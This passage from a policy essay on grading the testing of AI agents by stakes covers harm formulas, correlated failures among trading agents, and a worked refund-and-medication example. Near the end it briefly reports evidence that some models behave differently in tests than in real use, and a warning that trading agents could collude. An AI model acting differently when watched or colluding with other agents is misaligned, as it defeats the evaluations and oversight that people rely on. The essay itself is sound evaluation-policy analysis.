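where N is the number of times the system acts, p is the share of actions that go wrong, c is the share of those errors that someone catches in time, and h is the average harm from an error that gets through. If an agent handles 20,000 refunds a year, gets 1% wrong at an average cost of £40, and a clerk catches nine errors in ten, the company should expect to lose £800. Without the clerk it should expect to lose £8,000. The formula also works in reverse. Once the company knows how much harm it will accept, it can work out the highest tolerable p, which in turn determines how many trials it needs.

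An average can hide rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the severity of the result. They keep this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. They recommend a hard constraint against any deterioration in safety.

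Whether a failure can be reversed also affects how much harm it does. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it puts a file in the wrong folder, which someone can fix in seconds. The second sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. An ordinary accuracy test would give both agents the same score. To account for reversibility, a tester would first list the actions that can't be undone, then spend most of the test runs on those.

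The faster a system acts, the more harm it can do before anyone can react. An agent that pays out £100 every ten seconds can lose £36,000 in an hour, quite possibly before the first complaint arrives. Scale has a similar effect. An error rate that produces one wrong payment a week in one shop produces about 140 a day across a thousand shops.

Greater autonomy makes it less likely that someone will catch an agent's mistakes before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. When a person reviews an agent's work first, a bad suggestion is usually just annoying, which is how coding assistants became popular despite making many mistakes. Without that review, every mistake takes effect, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own.

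An agent can be autonomous in this sense even if it isn't allowed to spend money. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. He bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused his claim because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The chatbot only gave advice, but no employee saw the advice before the customer acted on it.

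How much a reviewer helps also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its drafts wrong and a clerk catches nine errors in ten, so 1% of the replies that go out are wrong. The company then improves the agent so that only 2% of drafts are wrong. If the clerk starts to skim because mistakes are now rare, and catches only half the errors, 1% of the replies are still wrong. Testers should therefore measure the agent and the clerk together, by slipping known errors into the clerk's queue.

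Some businesses are already giving agents more authority. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 80% of firms that answered the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

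### When many copies act alike

The formula above leaves out correlated failures, which raise the stakes. A thousand copies of one agent can be far more dangerous than a thousand unrelated agents with the same average failure rate, because the copies are more likely to fail together.

Suppose each of 1,000 trading agents makes a bad sale on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, there is about one bad sale a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If they are identical and all react to the same trigger, all 1,000 sell at once, on average once every almost three years. A market can absorb one bad sale, but a thousand at once may push the price down far enough to make other traders sell as well.

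Most real groups of agents will fall somewhere between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the number that fail on a given day has a variance of

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of agents and p is each one's chance of failing. With 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance eleven times as large as it would be if they were independent. Testers who run one agent at a time learn nothing about ρ, however many runs they do. Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut had the same problem, since each could probably have handled a dark junction by itself.

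In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England warned that firms with more advanced AI trading strategies might take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. Parliament's Treasury Committee later criticised the Bank for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected that assessment in a letter published in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, wrote that its tests would focus on herding, in which traders' similar behaviour could make a sell-off worse.

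In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) argued that regulators now need to know whether the financial system can observe and contain what firms' models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole system, returned to the subject in the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026). According to Business Quarter, the committee concluded that many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

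If testers only check each agent against its own objective, every agent can pass while the market crashes. Testers therefore need a pass mark for the group, such as the largest price fall allowed in the simulated market after bad news. They can then vary the share of traders that run on the same model and find the share at which the market fails.

The Bank is developing such simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) has language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The project was still under way in June 2026, and its aims include comparing these agents with traders that follow simple rules, finding out what makes the agents' behaviour correlated, and testing interventions. Breeden mentions two possible remedies to explore: writing public policy goals into the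 agents' objectives, and creating market-wide switches that would limit or halt trading if faulty models caused a crash.

Early experiments elsewhere have had mixed results. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error how much each action is worth. The Q-learning agents coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, in which everyone withdraws because everyone else does. The language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), however, language models varied less in their strategies than people do. They also priced assets close to their underlying value and showed only a slight tendency to form bubbles.

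These results don't show whether a market full of language models would be calmer or more fragile than a human one. Agents that stay close to the underlying value may steady prices on ordinary days, but if they all misjudge that value in the same way, fewer traders will take the other side. The two kinds of agent in the bank-run experiment also behaved differently, so a regulator can't test one design and assume that the rest behave similarly. Tests need to look for collusion as well as herding. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the policy committee, also warned that trading agents could collude.

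The committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited, so there is time to do this work. It wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority and independence, much as Rabanser and colleagues recommend for individual agents.

### One agent in three jobs

The example below applies these ideas to one AI agent in three jobs. It is not a rule, and its figures are invented. A mail-order company uses the agent to draft replies that a clerk checks. The company later lets it issue refunds of up to £100 on its own. A hospital then wants the same agent to change medication orders.

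For the drafts, the company accepts one wrong draft in 20 under any condition it tests. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit, it needs 59 trials without a failure, or 181 trials with at most four failures. The second plan is less likely to reject a good agent, since one that gets 1% of drafts wrong would pass 96% of the time. Testing eight conditions this way takes 1,448 drafts, which a clerk could read in about three days at a minute each. The company doesn't need to test whether the agent uses the same words each time, because variety does no harm here.

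The refund job has 20,000 requests a year, and the company accepts 100 wrong payments, or one in 200. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in their airline tests, so amounts should be among the first things the company varies. It should also repeat identical requests, since an agent that approves the same claim only three times out of five treats customers unfairly even if its average is acceptable. Payment systems can fail halfway through a payment, so the testers should check whether the agent tries again and pays twice.

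The hospital changes medication orders 100,000 times a year and will accept one dangerous change reaching a patient every ten years, or one in a million changes. If the agent acts alone, showing that it meets this limit takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A pharmacist who spent two minutes checking each trial would need more than 50 years of full-time work, and the trials would have to start over after an update to the agent.

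So the hospital redesigns the system to let the agent only propose changes. A separate program with fixed dose limits blocks some of them, and a pharmacist approves or rejects the rest. If at most one proposal in 100 is dangerous, and the two checks together miss at most one dangerous proposal in 10,000, the hospital meets its target. Supporting the claim about the agent takes 299 trials without a failure. Supporting the claim about the checks takes about 30,000 deliberately dangerous orders in a copy of the hospital's system, but a computer can run them all through the dose program, and the pharmacists need to see only those that the program misses.

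If the program misses one dangerous order in 100, about 300 reach the pharmacists, who must catch every one. If the pharmacists also miss one in 100, they would miss at least one of the 300 orders 95% of the time. If better rules cut the program's misses to one in 1,000, only 30 orders would reach the pharmacists, and they would catch them all 74% of the time. The hospital would gain more from improving the rules than from asking pharmacists to concentrate more. The testers should mix the dangerous orders with many ordinary ones, because people are more careful when they expect a trap. They should also include cases in which the patient's recorded weight is wrong, since that could make both checks fail at once.

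| | Drafting replies for a clerk | Issuing refunds alone | Changing medication orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors to vary | Rough wording, missing order numbers, outdated rules | The same, plus amounts, date formats, duplicate requests and interrupted payments, in every pair | Units, similar drug names, missing or old patient data, simultaneous edits and network faults, in every set of three, plus a search for worst cases |
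| Worst result tolerated | One wrong draft in 20 in any condition | One wrong payment in 200 overall and one in 50 in any condition | One dangerous change in a million reaching a patient |
| Minimum number of trials | 181 per condition, with up to four failures | About 1,830 past requests chosen at random and 460 per condition, with up to four failures in each set | Alone: 3 million without a failure. With both checks: 299 for the agent and 30,000 dangerous orders for the checks, without a failure |
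| Who tests | The customer-service team | Staff who didn't build the agent, followed by a pilot on 5% of requests | Outside testers and the hospital's pharmacists, followed by a supervised trial on one ward |
| What stops deployment | A fifth failure in any condition, or clerks who miss most planted errors | A fifth failure in any set, any payment to the wrong person, or a daily spending limit that doesn't work | Any dangerous order that gets past both checks, or any way for the agent to skip them |

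The company that sells the agent needs a stricter target than any one hospital. If 100 such hospitals buy the agent and each just meets its own target of one dangerous change in ten years, the company should expect ten a year in total. A faulty update could also cause most of them in the same week, so the company should send each update to a few hospitals first.

A pilot also needs its own pass mark. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent can move from a sandboxed pilot, where it can do no real damage, to ordinary use. The refund agent might process real requests for a month while staff make the payments, producing more than 1,600 comparisons without risking any money.

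### Objections to grading tests by stakes

A company that trains a general-purpose model can't grade the stakes before release, because it doesn't know whether customers will use the model to write thank-you notes or to change drug orders. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a policy report for the New Lines Institute, cites a related observation by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor that language models are largely absent from safety-critical work because testers can hardly anticipate all the conditions such complex models would encounter there.

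Grading each use instead of the model solves much of this problem, as the three jobs show. The developer can test the things every customer depends on, such as handling rough wording, and publish the conditions it tried. The hospital then tests drug names and dose units. This works badly for small customers with no testers of their own. It also fails to account for total stakes, which may be high for a model used in 50,000 jobs even when each customer correctly rates its own use as minor. Only the developer or a regulator can test for a fault that would affect all those customers at once.

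Any graded scheme also gives companies a reason to choose a low grade. Tamponi and colleagues worry about providers who choose their own robustness tests, and the same worry applies to providers who grade their own stakes. The refund company could call its agent "human-checked" because a clerk approves each refund, even if the clerk approves 400 an hour and has only nine seconds for each. Rabanser and colleagues raise a similar concern that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

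The remedy is to demand evidence for any claim that lowers the grade. If the company says clerks catch errors, it should plant 100 wrong refunds and report how many the clerks stopped. Someone who doesn't profit from the release should review the grade, and review it again after a serious incident. These steps won't stop a dishonest company, but they make an optimistic grade harder to defend. Dropping the grades wouldn't remove the incentive, because a company that had to test everything equally would have the same reason to make the single test easy.

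Once a test is well known, developers can train for it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game reliability scores without fixing the causes of failure, which would create a false sense of security. Breeden adds that models may become harder to evaluate, since there is evidence that some behave differently in tests than in real use. Both problems get worse as the stakes rise, because passing the test becomes more valuable.

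Training for a test can improve real performance, as when a robot practises in dim light because the test includes it. It's a problem when the score improves but the behaviour doesn't, and testers can check for this with new cases. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate them by renaming fields, reordering responses or injecting faults at different rates. Suppose an agent gets 98% of 500 published cases right but only 91% of 500 new ones built in the same way. The margin of error on that difference is about 3 points, so a gap of 7 suggests that the agent has partly learned the published cases. New cases help less with a model that can recognise any test, so the hospital and the refund company also need to check samples of real work.

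Testing takes time, and people can lose out while they wait. Breeden sees AI as a likely source of long-term growth and considers responsible adoption to be in everyone's interest, though she doesn't argue for lighter tests. In a hospital, the loss could be more direct. Suppose staff make one dangerous error in 5,000 changes to medication orders, and the agent with its two checks would make one in 20,000. At 100,000 changes a year, a six-month delay would mean seven or eight more dangerous errors.

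That calculation assumes the hospital already knows the agent's error rate, which the testing is supposed to establish. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the same delay would have prevented 40 errors. Carchidi cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who argues that generative AI largely skipped the stage in which engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic settings. She notes that generative AI had none of the sustained military development that drones had for 30 years, and that its rapid commercial release limited learning from early failures. An agent that drafts replies does not need 30 years of testing, and grading by stakes is useful partly because it lets such an agent start work after a few days. The hospital can shorten the wait for the medication agent by having it make suggestions that nobody acts on while the formal tests continue.

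The most serious objection is that testing can't reach the highest grades at all. Butler and Finelli reached that conclusion about ordinary flight software in 1993. Carchidi argues that even the most capable learned models can't be trusted to work unsupervised where a failure would hurt someone, because their performance isn't guaranteed. He proposes instead that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Cummings would keep generative AI out of any role in controlling or supervising weapons.

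Carchidi's claim is too broad. Waymo's cars have driven far enough without a human driver that we can compare them with human drivers on injuries, though not yet on deaths. Banning all learned systems from operating without supervision would mean disregarding that record. Explicit rules also have limits. Engineers can read and check a rule that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, but if a neural network has misread the name of the drug, the rule will apply the wrong maximum.

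The objection is right about the top of the scale, but a graded scheme can accommodate it by making refusal one of the grades. EASA, for example, currently won't accept learned parts in aircraft at the two highest levels, however much they are tested. Before running any trials, the hospital can also refuse to let the agent change medication orders alone, because it can calculate that it would need 3 million of them.
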